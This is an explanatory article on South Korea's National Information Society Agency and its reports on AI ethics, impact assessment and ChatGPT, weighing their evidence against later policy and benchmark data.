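# The reports of Korea's National Information Society Agency on AI ethics, generative AI and digital risks

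## NIA and its report series

The National Information Society Agency (NIA, 한국지능정보사회진흥원) is a South Korean public body that researches digital policy and carries out digital projects for the government. Its staff run networks for public organisations, help ministries open up their data, build the datasets that Korean companies use to train AI, and work to close the digital divide. A few are policy researchers, who have published short reports on AI ethics since 2021 and on ChatGPT and other generative AI since January 2023.

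Measured by budget, those reports are a small part of NIA's work. In 2024 Hwang Jong-seong, then NIA's president, presented a budget of 686.9 billion won for the year, according to Asia Economy's *NIA Director Hwang Jong-seong*. A quarter of it was for AI: 112.4 billion won for national AI infrastructure, 52.7 billion for getting people and firms to use AI, and 5.37 billion for supporting national AI policy. The policy funding was less than 1 per cent of the total, and presumably it paid for much besides the reports.

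Hwang also planned to raise the AI share above half by 2027. NIA describes its mission as minimising the complications of technologies such as AI while maximising their usability. Because the agency promotes AI, it has an interest in what its reports conclude about the risks, though this doesn't show that any particular report is slanted.

### From computer networks to AI policy

NIA began in 1987 as the National Computerization Agency. According to NIA's *History*, it drew up the first master plan for a national computer network in 1989, served as the country's support centre for the Y2K problem in 1998, and took on technical support for electronic government in 2001. A separate organisation started as a computer training centre in 1984, ran computer classes in rural areas, opened a counselling centre for internet addiction in 2002, and became the Korea Agency for Digital Opportunity and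 Promotion in 2003. The two merged in 2009, which helps to explain why an agency that builds networks also studies technology's effects on society.

NIA has kept the same English name since the merger, but its Korean name changed from 한국정보화진흥원, roughly "Korea informatization promotion agency", to the present one, which adds the words "intelligent information society". NIA dates its launch under the new name to 2021. Older Korean documents that use the shorter name refer to the same agency.

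The agency's legal basis has also changed. In a 1998 notice, *전산망보급 확장과 이용촉진에 관한 법률 개정 추진*, the Ministry of Information and Communication (정보통신부) explained that it was moving the agency's founding provisions from a 1986 law on computer networks to the Framework Act on Informatization Promotion. The ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund's *National Information Society Agency (NIA)* wrongly traces the agency's founding in 1987 to the Framework Act, which did not yet exist. The current basis is Article 12 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) administers. Other articles of the Act deal with ethics and with social impact assessment, a government review of how a digital service affects society.

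### Whom NIA serves, and what it cannot do

NIA works under two ministries. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for technology policy, and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety is responsible for how the government uses technology. A typical example of NIA's work with the interior ministry is a contest in early 2026, which the ministry hosted and NIA ran. Members of the public proposed ways for AI to handle citizens' complaints and applications.

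NIA is not a regulator. The main duties listed by the ASEAN-Korea Cooperation Fund include giving expert help with national plans, operating networks, supporting standards and evaluating public-sector systems. None of them would let NIA order a company to change a product or fine it for refusing, so a recommendation in an NIA report is not binding until a ministry, a regulator or the National Assembly takes it up.

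Two other institutes write on similar subjects. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) dates from 1985 and has never been part of NIA, despite the similar English name. It is a research institute in the group that answers to the Prime Minister's office. It studies telecommunications, broadcasting, competition and regulation, and has closer ties to regulators than NIA does. Kim Heung-soon reported in *A Dedicated Organization for User Protection Policy in the Intelligent Information Age* that the Korea Communications Commission, then the regulator for broadcasting and telecoms, chose KISDI to house its centre for policy on protecting users from the effects of AI.

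The Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) covers the software industry and the law around it. Its reports can closely resemble NIA's. SPRi's *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (2017), a study of law for the "intelligent information society", reviews what the United States, the European Union, China and Japan were doing, then turns to Korea and proposes remedies for the gaps. The institutions differ more than their reports do, since NIA also carries out large public projects. Kim Hyeong-cheol, who became NIA's president at the end of March 2026, had earlier run SPRi, according to DigitalToday.

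NIA's standing in AI policy has risen since its best-known reports came out. South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. It provides for an AI Policy Center and a separate AI Safety Institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the science minister can establish, designate or operate the policy centre, whose job is to support policy development. The government gave that role to NIA. The centre opened on 30 June 2026 at NIA's Seoul office and works on policy, legal research and analysis of AI's effects, according to 강 (2026), in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*. The reports from 2021 and 2023 should be read as the work of an agency that advised on AI policy but did not yet have this statutory role.

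### The two series

*IT and Future Strategy* is a series on technology and social change. *The AI Report* covers current AI issues, and its first issue of 2023 was about ChatGPT. Both come from the AI and Future Strategy Center, a unit in NIA's policy division. NIA says the division finds new subjects for policy and does the long-range research behind national strategy.

Ten issues of *IT and Future Strategy* appeared in 2021. Their subjects included AI ethics, new technology, data and the COVID-19 pandemic, so the ethics issues alone do not represent the centre's work that year.

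*The AI Report* has a narrower purpose. According to the imprint, NIA plans and publishes it to analyse AI issues and trends around the world and to respond to the main questions they raise. 김's *ChatGPT는 혁신의 도구가 될 수 있을까?* (2023) ("Can ChatGPT be a tool of innovation?") is a good example of the form. Kim Tae-won (김태원), a researcher at the centre, listed ChatGPT as his co-author. The issue has thirteen pages of text, then a page on how he used ChatGPT to write it, a page of references and the imprint.

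Kim wrote the report almost entirely in short, nested bullets, with examples and asides in smaller notes underneath, and ended with a section of "implications". Korean officials write in much the same way. The government's AI strategy of May 2021, for example, has a similar layout of headings, bullets and starred notes. The format suits a busy civil servant who wants the gist, but it is less useful for checking claims. Kim listed sixteen references at the end but put no reference numbers in the text, so a reader who doubts a figure has to guess where it came from.

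These short reports are easy to confuse with NIA's academic journal, *정보화정책 (Informatization Policy)*, which has appeared since March 1994 and publishes scholarly papers four times a year. The reports are briefings for a wider readership. In 2023, after users complained that they could find NIA's research only on its website, the agency also put research reports on the main e-book platforms.

### Whose view is it?

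Two notices printed in the reports affect how to cite them. The first states that the Broadcasting and Communications Development Fund paid for the research, and requires anyone who presents the reports' contents to credit the research and development programme of the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government raises this public fund largely from broadcasters and telecoms operators.

The second is a disclaimer that the content may differ from NIA's official view. This is compatible with another line in the same imprint, which requires anyone who quotes or adapts the report to name NIA as the source, because NIA can be the source of a report without sharing its position. "Kim argued, in a report that NIA published" is accurate. "NIA's position is" goes too far, unless the agency has taken the same view elsewhere, and "the Korean government believes" goes further still. The ministry paid for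 the research, but that doesn't show whether anyone there agreed with the result.

The disclaimer probably should not carry much weight, since such wording is common in Korean policy publishing. The Korean National Commission for UNESCO printed nearly the same sentence in the issue brief *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 '준비도 평가'* by 이 (2024), a philosophy professor who was not on its staff. Kim, by contrast, was an NIA employee writing in a series that NIA planned, and the imprint names the agency's president as publisher. The report is decent evidence of what NIA's researchers were thinking and of what NIA was willing to release. For official policy, a statute or a ministry's strategy is a better source.

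### The AI Ethics Standards of 2020

Much of this writing draws on Korea's AI Ethics Standards, which the government issued in December 2020. The Ministry of Science and ICT, not NIA, prepared them with KISDI. The standards are not binding.

The Standards begin with three basic principles. *Human dignity* means that AI must not harm people's lives or their physical and mental health. *The public good of society* means that AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible, with attention to vulnerable people. The third, usually translated as *purposefulness of technology*, means that AI is a tool for human life, so its developers should pursue ethical aims by ethical means. Ten requirements apply these principles throughout a system's life, from development to use.

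| Requirement | What it asks, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect the rights and freedoms that all people hold equally |
| Privacy | Protect private life and limit the misuse of personal information |
| Diversity | Reflect the variety of users; keep bias and discrimination to a minimum |
| No harm | Do not use AI to injure people, and prepare for risks |
| Public good | Use AI for shared benefit as well as private gain |
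| Solidarity | Keep up ties between groups and consider future generations |
| Data management | Use data only for its stated purpose and watch its quality |
| Accountability | Make clear who answers for what among developers, providers and users |
| Safety | Prevent dangers and let users take control when a system goes wrong |
| Transparency | Tell people that AI is in use, and explain it as far as the setting calls for |

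These are so broad that almost nobody would object to them, a common problem with such lists. A company can endorse all ten and still not know how much bias is too much, or what to do when a fuller explanation would expose someone's personal data.

The government followed up on 13 May 2021 with a strategy for trustworthy AI, 관계부처 합동's *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021). The ministries were worried about incidents such as the one involving the Korean chatbot Iruda in January 2021. The strategy describes trustworthiness as a core value for putting AI ethics into practice and for making the public readier to accept AI, and lists its usual components as safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. The list leaves out solidarity and the public good, and the components it includes are closer to something an engineer could test. The strategy was also meant to help the industry grow,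 as its stated goal of public acceptance reflects.

### Generative AI and hallucination

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Kim contrasted it with discriminative AI, which sorts or recognises existing things. A program that decides whether a photograph shows a cat is discriminative, while one that draws a cat is generative. He added that discriminative models learn from labelled examples and generative ones from unlabelled data. This is roughly right, but ChatGPT doesn't fit it neatly, because its underlying model first learned from raw text by predicting the next word and OpenAI then trained it further on human feedback.

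A hallucination is a false or baseless answer that an AI model presents as fact. Kim described it as the AI giving a non-existent or wrong answer, as if it were seeing something that isn't there. The metaphor is slightly unhelpful because the error isn't one of perception. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly can produce a fluent sentence whether or not the facts support it, so its mistakes look just like its correct answers.

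### What kind of evidence the reports contain

NIA's researchers relied on several quite different kinds of material, and it is worth knowing which kind stands behind a claim before repeating it.

The ethics reports mostly compare documents, such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Korean policy. Anyone with both texts can check such a comparison. It can show that a Korean document lacks a provision, but not that Korean companies behave worse as a result.

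The ChatGPT report relies on collected examples. Half of Kim's sixteen references are news or magazine pieces, and the rest are mostly blogs and websites, along with an actor's Twitter account. This is understandable, because the report was written within two months of ChatGPT's release, when there was little else to collect. But an example shows only that something happened at least once. A ministry can't use these examples to judge how often ChatGPT gets an answer right, especially since people share striking successes online more than dull failures.

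Kim recommended that schools use AI to complement human teachers, not replace them. This is a sensible opinion, and he cited no trial comparing the two approaches.

In 2023 NIA polled the public on subjects including AI in everyday life and passed the results to ministries. If the sample and questions are sound, a poll is good evidence of what people think or say they do, but not of whether a technology is safe, since most respondents have no way of knowing.

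## Comparing international AI ethics with Korean policy

NIA's researchers compared Korean policy with UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in the tenth issue of *IT and Future Strategy*, dated 9 December 2021. UNESCO's member states had adopted the text sixteen days earlier, on 23 November, although the printed edition is dated 2022. The researchers probably had longer to study it. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), an intergovernmental committee drew up the draft between April and June 2021. Russia, China and others raised further amendments at the final conference, but the substance did not change.

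The Recommendation suits this comparison because it goes beyond general principles. 이 (Lee Sang-wook), the philosopher who wrote the Korean UNESCO commission's 2024 brief, considered it the most comprehensive international document on AI ethics up to 2021. In his account, earlier texts from bodies such as the OECD were closer to declarations of principle, while UNESCO also urged governments to take specific policy actions.

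### How NIA made the comparison

The report begins by summarising the Recommendation's four values and ten principles. The values are respect for human dignity and rights, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful coexistence. The principles, which include proportionality, human oversight and public literacy, are closer to instructions for people who build, use or govern AI.

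The researchers then sorted the norms of UNESCO, the Korean government and the OECD under eight themes. They took the themes from *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center looked for common ground in 36 sets of AI principles. An illustrative sorting, not NIA's own, shows how this works for the UNESCO principles and the ten requirements of Korea's AI Ethics Standards:

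| Harvard theme | UNESCO principle | Korean requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Privacy and data protection | Privacy; data management |
| Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Accountability |
| Safety and security | Safety and security; proportionality and do no harm | Safety; no harm |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Diversity |
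| Human control of technology | Human oversight and determination | None by name |
| Professional responsibility | Adaptive governance with many stakeholders | None by name |
| Promotion of human values | Sustainability; awareness and literacy | Human rights; public good; solidarity |

Most rows match well. This is expected because the Harvard themes are those that such documents tend to share, so sorting by them shows agreement better than it shows what is distinctive. Sustainability and literacy have to go under "promotion of human values", which is broad enough to include almost anything. None of the ten Korean requirements is named after the environment, which 관계부처 합동 (the ministries acting jointly) addressed in the preface to new ethics principles in August 2026.

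Putting provisions together in a table under "human control" also hides differences in their strength. The Recommendation says that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. The Korean Standards partly overlap with this under safety, where they ask that users be able to take control when a system goes wrong.

For a ministry, the last step is the most useful. The researchers took the eleven fields in which UNESCO calls for government action and set Korean measures beside them. The fields are:

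- ethical impact assessment
- governance
- data
- development and international cooperation
- environment
- gender
- culture
- education and research
- communication and information
- economy and labour
- health and social well-being

### Health, and the empty cells

In the health chapter of the Recommendation, UNESCO asks states to regulate health AI so that it is safe, effective and medically proven. Humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Patients should know when a system analyses their data and give informed consent. Where necessary, an ethics committee should review a system before doctors use it on patients. UNESCO also wants research into the effects of AI on mental health, and wants people to be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine.

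NIA's researchers looked for Korean measures that corresponded to requests like these. They cautioned that they might have left out policies that matched only loosely, so an empty cell in the Korean column does not prove that Korea has no policy.

This caution matters in health because general law can regulate medical AI without mentioning AI ethics. An approval rule for medical devices may cover diagnostic software, and a rule on patient consent may cover the data behind it. Someone looking for a close match to UNESCO's wording could miss both. A filled cell can also mislead, because it may describe an unfunded plan. The table works best as a list of places to investigate. To establish that a gap is real, a lawyer would have to work out what a patient could do under existing Korean law after an AI system made a harmful mistake.

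Gaps in wording are perhaps most likely in fields such as gender and culture. The May 2021 strategy by 관계부처 합동 traced the risks of AI to technical limits such as opaque reasoning and biased training data. A policy that starts from those problems will naturally cover data and safety more fully than the survival of minority languages.

### What NIA recommended

The main short-term proposal was to strengthen social impact assessment under Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The researchers wanted the assessment to include human rights norms and cover AI in the public sector. They also wanted the government to follow up on the findings, keep monitoring services, and have the power to obtain information.

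Of these, the power to obtain information would probably make the most practical difference. An assessor who wants to know whether a hiring system rejects more women than men needs the system's decisions and perhaps its training data, both of which the company may regard as trade secrets. Without a legal power to obtain them, the assessor has to rely on what the company volunteers. There is also a good argument for covering the public sector, because people claiming benefits can't switch to another provider if they distrust its AI, as a bank's customers can.

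The longer-term recommendations included wider participation in AI policy, coordination between ministries, and a balance between ethics and competitiveness. A government can organise coordination, but balance is harder to act on. Almost everyone supports it, yet a ministry still has to decide whether, for example, a fuller assessment justifies delaying a Korean product by three months.

The evidence for the longer-term advice is thin, since it drew on two outside experts. Their judgement may be informed, but it can't show that specialists generally agree, let alone what the groups missing from policymaking would ask for. The issue's account of the criticism of UNESCO has a similar weakness, because UNESCO's replies come from its own press conference. They show how UNESCO defended the Recommendation, but they are poor evidence that the critics were wrong.

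Lee was more candid about the difficulty of putting the draft into practice, even though a UNESCO national commission published his brief. Many member states agreed with the draft but told UNESCO that they lacked the institutions to carry it out, often because they were short of money or administrative capacity. Some did not know how to turn its principles into policies that suited their own societies.

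### What Article 56 covers

The Ministry of Science and ICT gives Article 56 the English title "Social Impact Assessments of Intelligent Information Services". The article comes after provisions on the digital divide and overdependence on technology, and just before a separate group of articles on safety and reliability. This placement suits the assessments, which are broader in scope than a technical test.

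The list of things to assess is long. Shin (2022), in *A Study on Implementation Plan for AI Service Impact Assessment*, grouped them under five heads:

- the safety and reliability of the service
- its effects on "information culture", which includes the digital divide, privacy and AI ethics
- its effects on society and the economy, including jobs, fair trade, industrial structure and users' rights
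- its effects on information security
- its effects on people's daily lives

Sunyoung Shin (신선영) published the paper in October 2022 while heading NIA's AI and Future Strategy Center, the unit that produces *IT and Future Strategy*. She found that Article 56 specifies who conducts an assessment, what kind of service they assess and the main items, but leaves out much of the ordinary procedure: how to choose the target and scope, carry out the assessment, analyse and publish the results, and gather opinions.

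The rule for Korea's privacy impact assessment, which Shin also described, is clearer than Article 56. A public body must carry out an assessment if, for example, it runs a file holding personal data on at least a million people, or sensitive data on at least 50,000. Officials can tell from these numbers whether the duty applies, but Article 56 gives them no comparable way to decide about a chatbot or a credit-scoring service.

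Jeong (2022), a legal scholar at Seoul National University, raised a different objection in *Introduction of the First AI Impact Assessment and Future Tasks*, which described South Korea as the first country to put AI impact assessment into national legislation but criticized it for doing so only in the public sector. This seems to contradict NIA's researchers, who had asked for public-sector AI to be covered. The disagreement may be about wording, because a law can make public bodies responsible for assessing services without limiting the assessment to services that the state runs. NIA's later trials covered finance as well as health care, which suggests that the agency did not think Article 56 applied only to government systems.

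### Shin's proposals

Shin first divided Korea's existing impact assessments into two types. A regulatory assessment, such as the one for the environment, affects whether a project gets a permit. This gives it force, but it costs a lot and can keep newcomers out of a market. A normative assessment, such as the one for gender or employment, is meant to encourage better policy. It is easier to introduce but may change nothing.

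Her AI cases came mostly from abroad, and they differ in what makes anyone comply:

| Case | What it involves | Why anyone would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Four levels of impact for automated decisions by government | The government requires it of itself |
| England's National Health Service | An algorithmic impact assessment designed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body | Companies need it to get access to a national collection of medical images |
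| ECP, a Dutch organisation | Questions for companies about an AI system's purpose, benefits, safety and values | Companies use it to check themselves |
| IEEE, an engineering body | Indicators of well-being, with repeated collection of data | Developers use it to track effects on people |

She also covered the risk framework that the US standards agency NIST was then drafting, the European research project SHERPA, and UNESCO's call for ethical impact assessment. Korea can perhaps learn the most from the British case, because the health service had something companies wanted and could attach a condition to it.

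In these cases, Shin mainly described designs. She reported no instance in which an assessment had changed a system or prevented harm, and the British scheme was only an announced trial. A ministry can therefore use her comparison to draft a procedure, but not to judge which procedure works. She also made small errors. For example, she wrote that the Dutch method has seven steps, but her table lists eight, apparently because one set of questions appears twice.

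Shin chose the normative type for Korea, on the grounds that the purpose was to improve policy and not to license products. She proposed to introduce it in stages:

1. The government would extend existing surveys of the country's AI capabilities, adding indicators for employment and other social and economic effects.
2. It would assess the safety of particular services while developers were still designing them, looking at privacy and at how well a system copes with cyberattacks. This would apply to public institutions, and private companies would get incentives to take part.
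3. It would add ethics and users' rights, and combine assessment before release with assessment afterwards.

The first stage only loosely assesses AI services. A national index can show that more firms have adopted AI, or that employment has fallen in some industry, but it can't show that one lender's system treats applicants unfairly. Ethics, the subject of the 2021 comparison, comes last in Shin's order, although her abstract puts it in the second stage. She seems to have chosen this order because statistics already exist, whereas someone still has to invent measures for ethical dilemmas.

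She also wanted a specialist organisation to run the assessments, private providers to help govern them, and a forum for citizens' opinions, which she considered essential. Services that keep learning after release would need repeated assessment. She wanted the results to inform policy, which she expected to make Korea more competitive in AI.

Shin's plan for enforcement is softer than the one in the 2021 issue of *IT and Future Strategy*, which called for a power to obtain information. She relied on incentives for private firms. A government could do both, since it can demand documents without making the assessment a condition of sale. With incentives alone, firms with the most to hide would have little reason to volunteer, so the government would tend to learn least about the services that worried it most. Shin did not address this problem. She acknowledged that she had only analysed existing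 literature, and that later research should involve policy designers, developers and civic groups.

### The trial assessments

According to Lee, NIA tried out the method in 2023 by assessing AI services in health care and finance, using surveys and in-depth interviews. The respondents were AI service providers and experts. They can explain how a system works and what worries them about it, but a provider may not know that its system fails a certain group of patients, or may not want to say so. The trials did not include patients or borrowers, despite NIA's earlier advice about wider participation and Shin's advice about citizens. For 2024, NIA planned to assess AI in education and transport and to include the general public. This improved the design, but people can report only the effects they notice, and a student may not know that software has marked her essay too harshly.

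Meanwhile the science ministry had KISDI develop a separate framework for ethical impact assessment. KISDI published a draft in November 2023 and a final version in 2024. Under this framework the government chooses a type of AI product or service, does a basic analysis of it, assesses its good and bad effects against the ten requirements of the AI Ethics Standards, and writes a report with policy proposals. Lee called KISDI's work a leading example of how Korea was carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation, and counted NIA's assessments as part of the same broad effort.

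KISDI's assessors assess how well a service meets an agreed list of ethical requirements, while Article 56 directs NIA towards wider effects, such as those on jobs and daily life. The two schemes are bound to overlap in practice because both cover privacy and safety. Lee thought that assessments like KISDI's should show companies what they lacked and how to fix it, not just give them a score. That advice would suit NIA's trials equally well, since interviews are better at uncovering problems than at ranking products.

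Korea has since added more assessments. Under Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, operators of high-impact AI should try to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released guidelines on AI impact assessment* dates the ministry's guidance to 22 January 2026. Asia Business Daily reported on another assessment, for digital inclusion, which public bodies are to carry out before they introduce new intelligent information services. According to Shin's history of environmental assessment, Korea once had separate assessments for population, traffic and disasters, but folded them into the environmental one because they duplicated each other. The new assessments could overlap in the same way, and a public hospital buying a diagnostic system could have to answer much the same questions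 about privacy and access several times, on different forms.

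## What NIA wrote about ChatGPT and generative AI

When Kim wrote his *AI Report* in January 2023, ChatGPT had been public only since 30 November 2022. Governments had not yet agreed on any texts about it like those NIA had for its 2021 comparison.

The report is a desk review of press and web sources and contains no original tests. Its only other material is a count on Google Scholar, two Google Trends charts and some samples of ChatGPT's output.

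Kim's explanation of the technology is slightly inconsistent. He wrote that a GPT model's performance depends on its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT of 2018. But he also noted that the older GPT-3 had the same number. He attributed the difference between the two to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he said made the model better at conversation. So ChatGPT's jump in popularity can't have come from size alone. Kim also credited free access, the simple question-and-answer format, and users who shared their results online.

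### What people were using it for

Kim sorted the uses into academic writing, programming, translation and correction, content, and a long list of others that included gift ideas, sermons and automatic comments on restaurant blogs. Programmers could ask ChatGPT to write simple code, find an error or explain an error message. Language learners could have it correct a sentence and explain the grammar. The actor Ryan Reynolds had it write a mobile-phone advert in his own style, including swearing. Kim's own samples were song lyrics apologising to neighbours for noise and an email asking a boss for a Friday off to watch Netflix.

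Kim found 1,370 papers related to ChatGPT on Google Scholar by 24 January 2023, and a nursing professor at Manchester had already named it as a co-author. Kim also named ChatGPT as a co-author, but the body of his report doesn't mark which sentences came from it, so readers can't tell whether a given prediction is Kim's or ChatGPT's.

He expected chatbots to threaten search engines, and compared the two in a table. A search engine looks up keywords and treats each query separately, while ChatGPT composes an answer and takes earlier questions into account. The table omits that a search result leads to a page whose author and date the reader can check, whereas the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave only an answer. This is probably the most important difference for a civil servant.

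### The fifty medical abstracts

In the part on academic writing, Kim reported that researchers had tested whether 50 medical abstracts written by ChatGPT could be detected. A plagiarism checker detected none of them, an AI detector 66 per cent and scientists 68 per cent.

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, took 50 real abstracts from five leading medical journals and asked ChatGPT to write its own versions from little more than the titles and journal names. Four reviewers each judged 25 abstracts, some real and some generated. They recognised 34 of the 50 generated abstracts, so the 68 per cent figure is correct. They also mistook 7 of the 50 real abstracts for fakes, which Kim didn't mention. The 68 per cent means little without that error rate, because a reviewer who called every abstract fake would score 100 per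 cent.

The reviewers were on the study team and knew that some of the abstracts were fake. A doctor skimming a journal doesn't get that warning and would probably catch fewer.

Kim's other two figures are less reliable. The 0 per cent was the median plagiarism score that one website gave the generated abstracts, not the share that it caught. The 66 per cent doesn't appear in the journal version, where the detector at the best threshold caught 86 per cent of the generated abstracts and correctly passed 94 per cent of the real ones. Kim probably took the 66 per cent from press coverage of an earlier version, because the journal published the paper three months after his report.

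He also cited the study under the uses of ChatGPT, though it is much better evidence of a risk. The generated abstracts contained invented patient numbers and results. The numbers were plausible because ChatGPT had learned that a study of high blood pressure should have many more patients than one of a rare disease.

### Would the errors go away?

Kim identified two limits of ChatGPT, the first being that its answers could be wrong or biased. Its training data ended in 2021, and it did better in English than in Korean because it was trained on more English text. It could also learn people's faults from their feedback. Worst of all, it could hallucinate, which was why the programmers' site Stack Overflow had temporarily banned answers written with it.

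Kim still expected these errors to decrease through trial and error as people used the system, and thought further training and expert checking could make it more accurate.

Nearly four years later, a benchmark called AA-Omniscience offers a reasonable way to examine this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses it to test their factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed, instead of admitting that it didn't know, on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort at 59 per cent. In late October the firm had published rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

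The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are false. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20 has a rate of 60 per cent. A model that gets only 40 right and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of 20 per cent, though it has given the same number of false answers. GPT-6.2 Astra is more like the first model, as only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate in the same test.

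Kim was probably right that accuracy would improve, but too optimistic about how. The rates all date from one autumn, so they can't show how far errors have fallen since January 2023. According to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a trade press report from September, that model had significantly reduced its hallucinations. But if use alone reduced errors, one would expect the big, heavily used models to have roughly similar rates, and they range from 4 to 59 per cent. How a company trains its model to respond when it lacks an answer seems to matter more, because even a better-informed model can still make one up.

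### Would it make money?

The second limit was commercial. Kim acknowledged that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took three and a half years and Facebook ten months, but he thought the comparison misleading because those companies had built solid businesses and ChatGPT was free. He pointed to Clubhouse, an audio app whose invitations had sold for tens of thousands of won, but whose users left when it ran short of things to listen to. OpenAI was planning a paid version with faster responses and higher limits, but Kim thought this only extended existing features and that the company still needed a "killer service".

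He also repeated an estimate that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT, without naming its source. The estimate was probably several times too high, since NIA's guidebook later that year gave a figure of over 100 million after two months.

His doubt about income was reasonable in January 2023, but it turned out to be wrong, as did his comparison with Clubhouse. Todd (2026) recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached 100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year, not money already collected over twelve months, but it does rule out the idea that nobody would pay.

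But Kim asked whether the income would be *sustainable*, and revenue doesn't settle that. Bernstein and Cummings, who argue that AI is a bubble, reported in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that Callum Williams of the *Economist* had compared several estimates, including theirs, of what companies must earn to justify their spending on AI infrastructure. The estimates ranged from 2.4 to 3.0 trillion dollars of additional revenue a year by 2030, about five or six times what the companies were making. The companies might earn that much. Customers are already paying for AI, but it is still unclear whether they will pay enough to cover the cost.

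### Creativity engines and the worry about learning

Kim ended with five implications. First, he expected developers to overcome the errors and very large AI models to become common. He was cautious about the next model, GPT-4, and reported that OpenAI's chief executive had in effect denied the rumour that it would have 100 trillion parameters.

The second was that people would make less effort to gain knowledge. Kim defined knowledge as a clear understanding gained through learning or practice, and said it could not exist without them. Search engines had made learning quicker, but he thought AI removed it altogether and so changed what knowledge means. This doesn't quite follow. By his own definition, a student who copies an answer from ChatGPT has finished the task without acquiring any knowledge, which is a more worrying conclusion than his.

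Third, Kim predicted that the age of the search engine would give way to the age of the "creativity engine". Until then, he wrote, companies had mostly used AI to recognise and classify things, because generative models were difficult and expensive to run. Cheaper computing, more data and new techniques had changed this, and he cited a list of more than 180 tools for language, images, music and science. He expected the effects to reach billions of workers, as some jobs disappeared and others grew or changed in unforeseen ways. He gave no estimate of which jobs would disappear, and the list he cited shows only what tools developers were offering.

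His fourth point was that technology can do harm as well as good. The dangers he listed for education were plagiarism, ghostwriting, unreliable results, copyright problems, unequal access and a decline in students' ability to learn. New York City had already blocked ChatGPT in its public schools. Kim preferred to let students use AI to prepare assignments and presentations, and to keep lessons for discussion, questions and personal feedback. He also wanted schools to teach students to recognise where information comes from and what automatically generated text can't do.

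This rested on the claim that a tool is neither good nor evil in itself and that everything depends on the user. His own report gives a reason to doubt that. A model that was trained on biased data, or that works worse in Korean than in English, puts some people at a disadvantage before anyone decides how to use it.

The last implication was about people's roles. Kim quoted the writer Nicholas Carr's fear that the internet was eroding concentration and memory, and responded by comparing AI to smartphones, which made it less important to remember telephone numbers and more important to find and connect scattered information. Kim argued that children who grow up asking AI would likewise compete on how well they handle it. That may be right, but judging an AI's answer takes some understanding of the subject, which looking up a telephone number does not. A study of students who had used ChatGPT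 would have strengthened the comparison, but the tool was only two months old, too new for such a study.

### Advice for public bodies

Later in 2023 NIA published another *AI Report*, this time on how public bodies could use generative AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's Directive to Utilize Generative AI in Public Sector*, NIA advised organisations to first find out what inconveniences staff or the public, then look for a service that fits the institution's specialised work. It recommended starting with tasks where AI would save a lot of time and money and also improve the service. Possible uses included exploring ideas, drafting documents, automating routine work and handling complaints.

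A public body needs more than the software before it starts using generative AI. NIA wanted the IT department, which understands the system, to work with the department that does the job, which can tell when the system's answer is wrong. It also asked for a continuing supply of data, expert staff and an institutional basis for the work. Kim, who spoke to the newspaper about the report, also recommended hands-on training and recruiting specialists.

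NIA considered two kinds of task unsuitable:

- answering questions that involve a complainant's personal or sensitive information
- work that needs a quantitative answer and not a conversational one

The first exclusion, of personal information, rules out much of the work on complaints, which were among the promising uses. A person who asks why the council has stopped her housing benefit, for example, can hardly do so without giving personal details. That leaves general enquiries, such as which form to fill in, and drafts that an official completes without entering the file into the AI. The restriction makes most sense when the data goes to an outside company's server. A public body with its own model could relax it, but Asia Business Daily described the cost of building one as astronomical.

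The second exclusion made sense for the models of 2023, which could make up plausible figures. The case for it is weaker now, as Todd notes that AI reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by September 2026. But to tell an official how many households in a district qualify for a grant, a model needs the right records more than good arithmetic, and without them it can still only guess.

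### The ethics guidebook

NIA's third publication on the subject in 2023, *생성형 AI윤리 가이드북* ("Generative AI ethics guidebook"), was for the general public. Its imprint gives the date as December 2023, which fits its mention of a fake video of Japan's prime minister from that November. NIA published it with the Korea Communications Commission. It came from an NIA team that deals with the harmful side effects of digital technology, not from Kim's centre, and only one of the five writers worked for NIA. The others were two lawyers, a professor and the head of an AI ethics association.

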